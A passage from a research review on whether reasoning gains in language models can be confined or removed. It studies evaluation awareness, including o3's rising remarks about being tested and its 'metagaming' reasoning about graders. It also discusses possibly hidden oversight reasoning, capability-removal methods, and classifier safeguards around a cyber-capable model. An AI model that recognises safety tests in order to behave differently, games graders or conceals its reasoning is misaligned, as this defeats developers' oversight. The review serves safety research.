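- *simulation*, such as working out the temperature of a cooling object after half an hour
- *fact retrieval*, such as recalling a theorem and using it
- *diagnosis*, such as finding the mistake in a faulty solution.

They used the benchmark on the models that Huan and colleagues had trained on mathematics, and on smaller models trained in the same way. RL produced fairly even results across the five skills, while SFT produced uneven ones. In a 4-billion-parameter model, SFT roughly tripled the score for diagnosis in mathematics, but enumeration and simulation fell below where they started. In the 14-billion-parameter model, calculation, simulation and especially fact retrieval fell. SFT on long chains of thought produced more even results than SFT on short solutions. Neither method carried over well to tasks that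 need little reasoning.

Component skills could explain why transfer is often stronger in one direction than the other. Suppose a mathematics problem needs only calculation, while a simulation problem needs both calculation and program tracing. If a model calculates correctly half the time and traces correctly a tenth of the time, and the two are independent, it solves 50% of the mathematics problems and 5% of the simulation problems. Mathematics training that raised calculation to 90% would raise the mathematics score to 90% but the simulation score only to 9%. Simulation training would practise both skills and could help a great deal with mathematics. This would fit the asymmetry in Guru, although nobody has measured these skills in Guru's models.

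Bai and colleagues do not show that each skill transfers as a whole from one subject to another. In a small model trained with RL, simulation was the strongest skill in mathematics, but calculation was the strongest in physics. Either the same skill develops differently in different subjects, or the questions for each skill differ in difficulty. The scoring program also graded only the final boxed answer, which suits tasks such as outlining an article poorly and may partly explain the weak transfer to them.

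They conclude that the kind of training matters more than how much it changes the weights, because SFT and RL changed the weights by almost the same amount. This result is surprising because SFT used a much higher learning rate, and it needs checking before anyone relies on it.

### Confining a gain by subject or by method

If gains follow methods, removing a subject from the training data does little to keep a model from improving at it. A developer might leave out every problem about AI systems but train the model on medical diagnosis. Diagnosing a patient and recognizing a safety test both involve weighing several clues against competing explanations. If practice on diagnosis makes the model better at this method, its reasoning about safety tests could improve too.

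Filtering training data by method seems more likely to confine a reasoning gain to one domain than filtering by subject, at least for specialized techniques. For example, double counting is useful in combinatorics, but it is hard to see how it would help a model recognize that it is being tested. Sahoo and colleagues could therefore be right that filtering by subject fails to confine a gain, but wrong that nothing can.

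The developer would have to control which methods the model learns. This is difficult with RL because the developer chooses the problems, but the model's own attempts determine the methods. SFT gives more control because the developer can choose the solutions too. But a long written solution contains much besides its main technique, such as the checking and backtracking that Ren and colleagues' model apparently learned from Countdown. Removing those habits from the training solutions might confine the gain, but it would probably eliminate much of the improvement in mathematics.

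The methods developers most want are also likely to be the hardest to confine to one domain. Weighing explanations, looking for counterexamples and checking conclusions are valuable in medicine, law and science because they apply to so many problems, and a model could also use them to reason about its own situation. Goudarzi and colleagues' design could test this directly if medicine and the model's own situation were the two topics, and two of these methods replaced invariants and double counting.

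## Whether reasoning training makes models better at reasoning about themselves

If Sahoo and colleagues are right, a model that improves at mathematics or logic should also improve at working out its own situation. None of the training experiments described so far measured this. A clean test would be to train a model on mathematics or logic only, keep its knowledge about AI fixed, and measure its reasoning about itself before and after. A limited search of work published up to October 2026 found no such experiment.

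To study whether reasoning training improves models' reasoning about themselves, Sahoo and colleagues propose the Mirror Test, named after the experiments that check whether animals recognize themselves in a mirror. Researchers would test a model before and after any reasoning training on four kinds of task: identifying itself, telling tests from real use, making inferences about training, and predicting the effects of its answers. Sahoo and colleagues have not tried this on any model. The closest evidence comes from studies of evaluation awareness, and all of it has other possible explanations.

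### Knowledge, skill and habit

Suppose a chain of shops secretly sends inspectors who pose as customers. A shop assistant may know this, and be able to work out that a customer who asks oddly thorough questions is an inspector, yet never wonder whether she is serving one. Reading the company's guide to inspections would give her more facts to reason from, and a course in reasoning might help her draw conclusions from them. A bonus for every good inspection report would probably make her wonder about customers more often, even if her guesses were no better.

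A model's knowledge, skill and habits could also change separately. Theorem 1, which links better reasoning to greater situational awareness, depends on an improvement in skill. More text about AI in the training data would instead add knowledge. Some training may change only a model's habits, making it more likely to check whether it is being tested. A model's benchmark score could also rise because it recognizes the benchmark's format, or because it starts to write down a distinction it already represented internally.

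### How researchers measure situational awareness

The best-known benchmark is the Situational Awareness Dataset, which Rudolf Laine and colleagues published in 2024. According to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), it has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. In one category, the model reads short texts and has to say whether they come from a test or from real use. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, quotes one item in which the model has to say whether a question is "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior".

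A model could get many such questions right without much reasoning. *Exploring out-of-context reasoning (OOCR) fine-tuning in LLMs* suggests that models learn to distinguish tests from real use through pretraining on papers, articles and code about AI development. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and found that tests of situational awareness had not separated self-knowledge from memorization. They rated situational awareness in these models "weakly implausible", largely because the study with the soundest methods found evidence against it.

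Uuk and colleagues also report that scores on the dataset correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Models that know more in general tend to do better on questions about themselves. Like the correlation between mathematics and coding scores, this does not show that improving one ability improves the other.

Newer benchmarks focus on evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 test transcripts and 333 transcripts from real use, and asked them questions such as whether a subtly wrong answer would have harmed anyone, or whether the user already seemed to know what a good answer looked like. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial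 families, the newest model scored highest, though newer models differ from older ones in much more than their reasoning training.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers asked. On two benchmarks of realistic coding and office work, GPT-5.4 classed at most 5% of the transcripts as tests when asked about the motive behind them, but more than 89% of the same transcripts when asked about their origin. Both answers are defensible, since a benchmark can contain a practical task. The writing style of the model in the transcript also mattered. All the models judged Claude's real conversations to be more like real use than those of GPT or Gemini.

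Li and colleagues measure how well a model can recognize a test when asked, which they treat as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted. Other researchers count how often a model mentions in its chain of thought that it may be in a test, or check whether its internal activity distinguishes tests from real use. These measures often give different results. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several of them across 37 open models and found that they did not measure a single trait. Models that spotted tests did so mostly because they were sensitive to the format of benchmarks.

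### The rise from 2% to 20.6%

The result that looks most like the predicted effect comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In September 2025 they reported on an RL run from the training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and took place before any safety training. They gave early and late versions of the model alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In one test, the model has to record measurements that exceed a permitted limit, and the researchers check whether it falsifies the log.

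The share of responses in which the model wrote in its chain of thought that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though the training had included no alignment tests.

However, when the researchers showed the model transcripts and asked which came from tests, its accuracy did not improve significantly over the same period. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that the training changed how readily the model mentions testing rather than how well it recognizes tests. Its accuracy may have improved slightly, but a tenfold rise in remarks without a clear gain in accuracy fits their explanation better than an improvement in skill.

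On tests of engineering ability, the model never said that it was in an alignment test, at any point in the run. It could already tell the two kinds of test apart to some extent, and training made it mention alignment tests more often.

In the log test, remarks about oversight from outside the story became steadily more common while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. So the result, at least in that test, is not explained by the model writing more and having more chances to mention tests.

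A better explanation may be that the training rewarded thinking about graders, since a model in RL may earn more reward if it considers how it will be scored. Schoen and Nitishinskaya call such reasoning *metagaming*, by analogy with a player who chooses a move using knowledge from outside the game. Unlike remarks about alignment tests, metagaming increased on both alignment and engineering tests. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports a related change, in which a model came to follow hints about reward over direct instructions as this kind of training went on.

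If this explanation is right, the run is a poor test of Sahoo and colleagues' prediction. Even if every task had been about code or mathematics, each would still have given the model practice at thinking about how it would be graded. So the model may have practised reasoning about its own situation directly, rather than carrying over a skill from another subject.

A model can reason more about graders without reasoning about them better. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes correctly inferred that it was being tested but named the wrong organisation as the test's author. OpenAI's model sometimes recognised an alignment test but was wrong about which behaviour the test rewarded.

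More text about AI probably didn't cause this rise, because a model in an RL run learns from its own attempts rather than from new documents. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes a separate, short course of alignment training in which the remarks became more frequent even though researchers had removed every example that mentioned being in a test.

Other kinds of training also have this effect. In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over training. Hobbhahn's understanding is that the increase came mostly from the alignment stage, and he suggests that it may reflect a different form of awareness.

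Metagaming in the log test dropped from 54.9% of responses at the end of the capabilities run to 2.7% by the release of o3. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell whether the model stopped reasoning about oversight or only stopped writing that reasoning down.

### One open model at each stage of training

Outside researchers can study this question in OLMo 3 because its developer released versions of the model from every stage of training. After pretraining, the model goes through SFT, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it to favour the better of two responses, and finally RL with checkable rewards.

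Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, gave versions of OLMo 3 from different stages of training 444 harmful or adversarial requests, eight times each. At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of the chains of thought mentioned that the request might be a test. The rate was much higher during supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply after direct preference optimization, and then rose about 1.5-fold during reinforcement learning.

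Comparing two finished models makes the role of RL clearer. OLMo 3.1 had about three more weeks of RL than OLMo 3, with the same base model and the same data at every stage, and it mentioned tests nearly twice as often. New text about AI can't easily explain that difference, so RL must have contributed, but the increase could come from better inference or from a stronger habit of mentioning tests. Bharadwaj and Kirk also did not separate the RL problems by subject, so their result can't be attributed to training on mathematics or logic in particular.

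The high rate during SFT has a simpler explanation in the training data. Bharadwaj and Kirk examined training responses to 6,735 safety prompts and found that 21% of the responses used for SFT already mentioned a possible test. Another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, had written the SFT responses. Training a model on a stronger model's chains of thought may pass on this habit along with the reasoning.

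*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* adds measurements of activity inside OLMo. The researchers took 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study, where each pair had one version describing a test and an otherwise identical version describing real use. They calculated the average difference in activity between the two versions and checked whether it also separated benchmark questions from real conversations. It already did in the base model. The separation became clearer after SFT and changed little during DPO and RL.

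They also counted how often the models showed any sign of awareness across 3,000 responses to questions from an honesty benchmark.

| Stage | OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters | OLMo 3, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After SFT | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After DPO | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Final reasoning model | 3.2% | 6.1% |

In the larger model, the written signs became more common in the final stage while the internal distinction stayed about the same. This fits what we would expect if training made the model express more of what it already represented. But nearly all of these signs were weak or ambiguous, and the researchers cut responses off at 1,024 tokens, so they may have missed later remarks in long chains of thought.

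The internal measure also predicted individual responses poorly. Prompts that scored as more test-like were hardly more likely to produce a remark about testing, with correlations below 0.19 in all six models. In most of them, a random direction in the model's activity predicted the remarks just as well. Yet several models made more of these remarks when the researchers pushed the models' internal activity towards the test side. The internal distinction can therefore influence what a model writes, but it doesn't explain when a model normally brings up testing.

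### Reasoning models and ordinary models

It would be useful to compare reasoning models with counterparts that differ only in lacking reasoning training, but the same search turned up no such comparison.

The existing figures compare models that differ in more than their reasoning training. Li and colleagues, who built EvalDetectBench, cite work by Apollo Research in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of runs on some scheming tests. Models without a chain of thought mentioned it less than 1% of the time, although their behavior did not clearly suggest they were unaware. A model that writes no reasoning has little opportunity to mention that it might be in a test, so this gap would exist even if both kinds of model were equally good at recognizing tests.

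Reasoning models don't always mention being tested, either. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) studied how 15 reasoning models respond to hints about a preferred answer. In 11 of them, fewer than 5% of the chains of thought treated the task as a test, whatever form the hint took. The rate depends so much on the task that a figure from a scheming test doesn't show how often a model thinks about tests in general.

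### Larger models give different reasons

Comparing models of different sizes is another indirect test, because larger models usually reason better. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that evaluation awareness increased with size in four families of models. This fits the prediction that better reasoning helps models reason about themselves, but larger models also know more about AI and remember more benchmarks, which could explain the increase instead.

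In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (September 2026), Singh and Chaudhary studied how models of different sizes recognize tests. They gave 400 prompts to six models with 1 billion to about 14 billion parameters. Half the prompts came from the Situational Awareness Dataset, and the other half were school mathematics problems and real conversations. Each model had to classify each prompt as coming from a test or from real use and explain its answer. A larger model then sorted the explanations by type.

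In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the explanations relied on surface features, such as a multiple-choice layout or obviously invented names. That share fell to about 60% in models with 12 billion parameters or more. About 35% of the larger models' explanations instead referred to a remembered benchmark or included reasoning about the prompt's purpose.

Singh and Chaudhary also estimated how much each word contributed to the verdicts of two Phi-3 models. 5% of the words and word pieces accounted for about 70% of the total effect in the smaller model and about 45% in the larger one. The larger model's verdicts seem to depend on more of the prompt, which is consistent with the explanations it gave.

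This is some evidence that larger models rely more on inference when they recognize a test, but it is weaker than the 35% suggests because that figure combines reasoning with memory. Recognizing a problem from a famous benchmark takes knowledge rather than better inference. Singh and Chaudhary also acknowledge that the explanations may differ from what determined the answer. None of the models received extra reasoning training for the study, so it can't separate the effect of better reasoning from the other effects of size.

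### What a decisive test would look like

A decisive test could use models much like those that three groups made from Qwen3-14B-Base by training it on mathematics alone. Each version would answer pairs of questions with the same logical form, one about the model and one about something else. For example:

- Every model in group K finished training before March. No model that finished training before March has passed the audit. You are in group K. Have you passed the audit?
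- Every clinic in region K opened before March. No clinic that opened before March has passed the audit. The Elm Street clinic is in region K. Has it passed the audit?

The answer to both is no. The questions supply all the facts, so a model gains nothing from having read more about AI. The two sets also share a format, so learning it should help equally with both. Suppose accuracy on the clinic questions rises by eight points after mathematics training. If accuracy on the questions about the model rises by about as much, the prediction has passed a fair test. If it stays the same, the training has improved general inference without improving inference about the model, which Sahoo and colleagues say cannot happen. If neither score rises, the training has not improved general inference, so the experiment has not tested the prediction.

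With 1,000 questions of each kind and accuracy near 50%, the change in a score between two versions of a model has a standard error of up to about 2.2 points, so a gain of eight points would be easy to distinguish from chance, but a gain of two would not.

These questions test only whether a model can apply a rule to sentences about itself. In practice it would have to find the premises too, so a harder set should leave some of them out and let the model gather them from a conversation. A separate quiz on facts about AI would check that the model's knowledge had stayed the same.

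How often a model mentions that it may be in a test needs to be measured separately, without asking it about tests. Researchers could give each version of the model a mix of test prompts and real requests and count how often its output mentions the possibility of a test. If training raised the rate from 2% to 20% on both, the model would mention tests more often but be no better at telling them from real requests. Most of the studies above count these mentions only in tests, so they cannot show whether the model got better at telling the two apart.

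The training needs controls as well. RL on mathematics still involves a grader, so the model might learn to think about graders even though the problems never mention one. SFT on written solutions avoids this if the researchers first remove any solutions that contain speculation about tests. Another copy trained with random rewards would be a useful control, as with the science training in Guru. Since the same mathematics training had opposite side effects in Qwen and Gemma, the experiment would need more than one base model.

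## Attempts to confine or remove one capability

Researchers can also test whether abilities are separable by removing one from a model and checking what else it loses. If abilities were strictly inseparable, every attempt would either fail or damage the model's other abilities, but several have done neither. For example, researchers have trained models that know much less about biology but are nearly as good as ordinary models at unrelated subjects. Most of these successes withhold knowledge, though, while the argument for inseparability is about reasoning.

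### Leaving text out of pretraining

The simplest method is data filtering, in which the developer removes text about a subject before pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology related to biological weapons. They had a language model compile a list of key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. In the strictest version, they discarded every document in the training data that contained at least two of the terms, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small classifier checked such documents from the last stage of pretraining and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

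O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a benchmark of relatively harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Its questions have four options, but always picking the longest scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version of the benchmark that never showed the options side by side, and the models trained on filtered text did no better than chance on it. The researchers found no loss in those models' common sense, text comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

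The filtered models resisted relearning the missing knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject. That is more than ten times as much training as models protected by existing methods had withstood.

The models were fairly weak and had not been trained to follow instructions or reason, and the tests mostly required short answers. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether filtering would affect long chains of reasoning. Test scores were also an imperfect measure of knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false documents about the subject, scores often went up. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with biological concepts, which helped them guess.

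### Storing a subject in weights that can be deleted

Filtering works only if the developer finds the relevant text, because the model learns from whatever the filter misses. *Gradient Routing* (2024), by Cloud and colleagues, introduced a training method to address this problem. The developer controls which weights each piece of text can change, so that knowledge of a subject collects in a known part of the network, and then deletes that part.

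Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version called *selective gradient masking* in *Beyond Data Filtering*, as part of a research programme run by Anthropic. To remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, they first reserved one of the 32 attention heads in each layer for biology, along with 64 of the 4,096 units in the layer's other main component. They then divided the training text into three groups and treated each differently.

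| Training text | Weights used to predict it | Weights it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as another subject | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

For text labelled as biology, the training program calculates the gradient for every weight, then sets it to zero outside the reserved part, so only the reserved weights change. For text labelled as another subject, the program temporarily sets the reserved weights to zero, which trains the rest of the network to work without them. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

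The unlabelled group may still contain some biology. But once the reserved weights have begun to specialize in biology, they also respond most to unlabelled biology, so they store most of what the model learns from it. Shilov and colleagues measured this by removing Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In one run, they left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model retained about as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens, which is less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

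In the Wikipedia experiment, deleting the reserved weights from a 254-million-parameter model made it worse at predicting biology articles than a model trained without those articles, and even worse than one trained without articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well. Its performance on general subjects fell only slightly, to the level of an ordinary model trained with about 5% less computation. The drop was larger for medicine, chemistry and the environment. Filtering out biology articles alone made a model worse at predicting articles on these related subjects, and the model with deleted weights was worse still. This is as expected, since an article about a disease assumes some knowledge of cells.

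Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. For each subject, they added a small module that the developer can switch off separately. Their 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a relatively rare programming language. With a module switched off, the model did about as badly on that subject as a model trained on filtered data, and it did almost as well on general text as a model trained on everything.

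One of their smaller experiments shows a limit of all these methods. They trained models on children's stories sorted by topic and compared each with an ordinary model trained on every topic. A model trained without the stories about deadlines could still predict them as well as the ordinary model could 65% of the way through its training. For a model with the deadline module switched off, the figure was 61%. A model can still learn much of what it needs to predict a story about a deadline, such as grammar and how characters behave, from stories on other topics.

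### Unlearning after training

Removing knowledge from a finished model would take less computation than training a new one. *Unlearning* methods adjust a trained model so that it does badly on one subject and normally on others. One of them, circuit breaking, changes the model's internal activity on the unwanted subject until it no longer resembles the original, while keeping its activity on other text the same. In O'Brien and colleagues' first tests, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering and had similarly small effects on general abilities.

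However, the knowledge tends to come back quickly. Shilov and colleagues retrained several models on a mixture of biology and other text until they predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model. A model treated with RMU, a leading unlearning method, needed only 50 training steps. The model with deleted weights needed 350, as many as the model trained on the most strictly filtered data.

O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking lost its effect even after further training on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. That text could not have taught the model the missing biology facts, so they must still have been in its weights. Unlearning is therefore poor evidence that one ability can be removed without the others, because it may only hide the ability.

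Unlearning can also damage reasoning. *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested models that process images and text. Every method that changed the weights reduced general reasoning on every part of the test, although none was aimed at reasoning. Another method, which disrupts the model's activity during its chain of thought, left some models repeating "wait" over and over. The damage was close to what strict inseparability would predict, but it depended on the method, and the researchers reduced it by leaving alone the directions of internal activity that reasoning relied on most.

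### Separating memory from reasoning in the weights

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for a general difference between the weights a model uses to recite and those it uses to reason, rather than choosing a subject to remove. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

Their method uses the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply a model's errors increase as its weights move in a given direction. They averaged the curvature over a large amount of text. The average is low for a direction the model uses only to recite one passage, because changing it increases errors on that passage alone, and high for a direction the model uses for many texts.

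They split each weight matrix into components and estimated each component's curvature as a product, λ × μ, where λ comes from the gradients on the matrix's output side and μ from the activity on its input side. They kept components in descending order of curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. Suppose a matrix has two values of λ, 3 and 1, and two of μ, 4 and 1. The four products are 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. The first is 60% of the total, so the method keeps that component and sets the other three to zero.

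Merullo and colleagues edited three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B in this way. The table shows how much of its original score the model kept on different kinds of task.

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

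The edited model could still do logic after losing most of its memorized text, so logic and memorization depend on partly different weights. Its drop in mathematics seems to come largely from arithmetic errors. In one problem, it correctly worked out that three cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep, in the same words as the original model, but then added them up to 220 instead of 260.

The logic scores may overstate how well reasoning survived, because a model can get the right answer by faulty steps. In one example that the paper presents as an improvement, the edited model correctly evaluated "False or not (True) and False" as "False", but it wrongly judged "False or not (True)" to be true along the way. Merullo and colleagues also do not claim to have removed memorized text permanently, and say that further training may bring it back.

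### Switching off one kind of reasoning

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) identified the neurons (individual units of a network) that mattered most for one task, switched them off and tested the model on other tasks. Switching off neurons for formal reasoning, which included arithmetic, logic and code, lowered accuracy by 32.0% on other formal tasks but by only 3.0% on tasks involving language, physical reasoning or social reasoning. Switching off neurons for social reasoning had a smaller and less selective effect, lowering accuracy by 7.9% on other social tasks and by 2.0% on the other types of task.

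These results suggest that reasoning about formal problems and reasoning about people depend on partly different neurons. They also suggest that arithmetic, logic and code share many neurons, which may help explain why training on one often improves another.

*Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports that removing one or two directions from the activity in a single layer reduced accuracy on logical inference to about chance, while general knowledge, working memory and multiplication were largely unaffected. One or two directions seem too few to contain an entire reasoning ability. They may instead carry the verdict, valid or invalid, from the part of the network that computes it to the part that produces the answer, in which case removing them would lower accuracy as much as removing the reasoning itself.

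*Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent* (2026) reports a similar collapse in coding scores. Deleting a region containing 0.5% of the weights reduced three base models' HumanEval scores to zero. The models still worked as language models, and deleting the same number of comparable weights elsewhere did not have this effect. But a model that can no longer write a working program may still be able to describe the right algorithm in words.

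Some abilities have been harder to remove. *SCALPEL* (2026) tried to remove the ability to do each of 24 tasks, one at a time, from a model with 1 billion parameters. Performance on the targeted task fell in every case except spatial reasoning, where it rose slightly. Other abilities declined a little, and the model generally became worse at predicting text.

Removing one ability without harming others does not show that it can be improved without improving them. Logic and social reasoning, for example, might each need some neurons of their own but also share a mechanism. Removing the neurons specific to logic would then impair only logic, while improving the shared mechanism would benefit both.

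### Cybersecurity in Claude models

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, it said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training. The announcement does not describe these efforts or compare the model with a version trained without them.

On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1%, against 73.8% for its predecessor, Opus 4.6. It improved on most of the other benchmarks in Anthropic's announcement. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety report, also describes the two models' cyber abilities as similar. A partly successful attempt to limit cyber ability would produce this pattern. But the score might have levelled off anyway, and without an unrestricted version for comparison, there is no way to tell.

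Later models improved at cybersecurity even without special training in it. With its safeguards off, Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests, according to Anthropic's safety report on Opus 4.8. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld cyber-focused training from both Opus 4.8 and its successor, Opus 5. Opus 5 improved again, probably because of general gains in capability, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model.

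Opus 5's improvement was uneven. In one of Anthropic's tests, it found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time, close to the 80% of Mythos 5, the company's most capable model. But it turned them into working attacks in only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic presents this gap as the intended result of not training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks.

The ability to find vulnerabilities seems to have developed along with general coding ability, as expected if the non-separability argument is right. Leaving out practice in attacks may have kept the ability to build them lower. But the missing practice may not explain the whole gap, because the two models differ in other ways and building a working attack may be harder than finding a flaw.

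### Withheld facts and withheld methods

Most of the capabilities that filtering and masking have removed, such as virology, Spanish and Lisp, consist largely of facts and vocabulary. Specialized facts tend to appear in a limited set of documents, so developers can keep a model from learning them by leaving those documents out. But a method of reasoning, such as weighing competing explanations, can appear in text on almost any subject, so filtering by subject does little to keep a model from learning it.

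Masking has the same limitation. Deleting the reserved weights removes what only those weights have learned. If the rest of the network has learned from medical text how to evaluate explanations, that ability remains after the deletion, and the model may be able to use it on other subjects.

A developer who wanted to withhold a method in only one domain would probably have to train the model not to use it there. That is closer to changing a habit than to removing knowledge, and filtering training data seems to work less well on habits. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two projects that filtered out toxic and other harmful text. After safety training, models trained on the filtered data were sometimes easier to manipulate than those trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts but not for general tendencies, such as a willingness to comply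 with harmful requests.

A successful experiment would produce a model that has the facts it needs in two domains but can apply a method of reasoning in only one. For instance, the model might weigh clues about a patient's illness correctly but fail to weigh equally clear clues about whether it is in a safety test. A search of the literature found no experiment that had done this. This is only weak evidence that it can't be done, since the search was brief and few researchers have had a reason to try.

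The successes with facts count against the belief that everything in a neural network is too entangled to separate. They don't refute the narrower claim by Sahoo and colleagues, which doesn't cover training that only adds facts. They also don't contradict Corollary 1, which rules out only a general method that provably confines a gain in reasoning.

### Supplying or reconstructing the missing facts

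Withholding facts may not be enough if someone can give them to the model. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and asked them with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the passage. Models treated with circuit breaking did badly even with it, because that method disrupts how a model processes the subject. But no model withstood further training on the subject combined with the passage, even when the researchers had used both methods. Shilov and colleagues expect masking to be just as vulnerable to information in the prompt.

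This supports Sahoo and colleagues' reply that a conversation can supply the premises that filtering withholds, such as how safety tests work.

There is less evidence on whether a strong reasoner could work out the missing facts for itself. Roland and colleagues compared models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. On the withheld subjects, the gap between models trained on filtered data and models trained on everything grew with size, so the larger models did not make up for the missing text by reasoning. But the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, and none of the models had received the reasoning training that today's leading models receive.

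Whether a model can work out a fact it was never taught probably depends on the fact. Reasoning alone will not reveal which gene regulates dentin mineralization, but a model's own situation may be easier to work out. If a model knows that it is software and that companies test software before releasing it, it can infer that someone may be testing it, even if it has never read about safety tests for AI.

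## What non-separability would mean for developing chosen capabilities

A developer that can't keep a dangerous ability out of a model can still decide who uses it. The largest AI companies now do this with cybersecurity, where the same skills help both people who repair software and people who break into it.

### One model under two names

In September 2026, Anthropic released a single model as two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic, they have identical weights but different safeguards. Fable is for general use and blocks high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it. Axios reported that OpenAI similarly limited the full cyber capabilities of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, to a small group of testers that month.

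Fable's cyber safeguards work in two stages. A probe reads the model's internal activity in every conversation and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations and, together with the probe, decides which to block. On most interfaces, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers the flagged requests instead.

With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 turned known Firefox crashes into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts (98%), compared with 22 (about 9%) for Opus 4.8. Fable has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic says its cyber performance is nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8 because its safeguards consistently intervene on such tests. Anthropic did not publish a score for Fable, but its success rate is probably also about 9%.

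The classifiers restrict access to the ability but leave it in the model. Anyone who stole the weights could use the full model without the classifiers. A user could also reach the ability by getting around the classifiers, which Anthropic considers extremely difficult but not impossible. The classifiers also block some harmless work.

A developer can add this kind of control after training, even if reasoning ability is non-separable. But the control is harder to apply to a model's reasoning about itself. If a model works out that it is in a safety test, the developer has no customer to turn away. A probe might detect the reasoning, but handing the task to a weaker model would defeat the purpose of the test, which is to learn how the stronger model behaves. The developer would have to discard or redesign the test instead.

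### Cyber skill without cyber training

Anthropic began restricting access in this way with Claude Mythos Preview, which it chose not to release generally in April 2026 because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), attributes this skill to the model's strength in coding and reasoning. Anthropic's security researchers more explicitly describe the skill as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", in a passage quoted on a personal blog (harshitrathod, 2026).

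This is a developer's account of its own model, and there was no comparison version to test it against. But later models fit the same pattern. Working Firefox attacks rose from 22 out of 250 for Opus 4.8 to 131 for Opus 5, although neither model had cyber-focused training. On ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, Anthropic reports that complete attacks rose from 2 to 99 in 410 attempts.

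In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 5 was still worse than Mythos 5 at building cyberattacks. But the UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated computer networks and found it about as capable as Mythos 5. It completed the whole attack on one simulated company network in 8 of 10 attempts, although nobody was defending the network.

A developer that wants the best possible coding model seems likely to also get considerable hacking ability. This is good evidence of transfer between two neighbouring domains, but much weaker evidence of transfer between distant ones, because looking for a security flaw is a kind of debugging and uses many of the same methods. Better debugging need not make a model better at working out how its developers trained it.

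### Whether specialised models keep up

If a specialised model could match a general one at its own task, developers could give up generality without losing much. OpenAI's experience with competitive programming suggests that they may not be able to.

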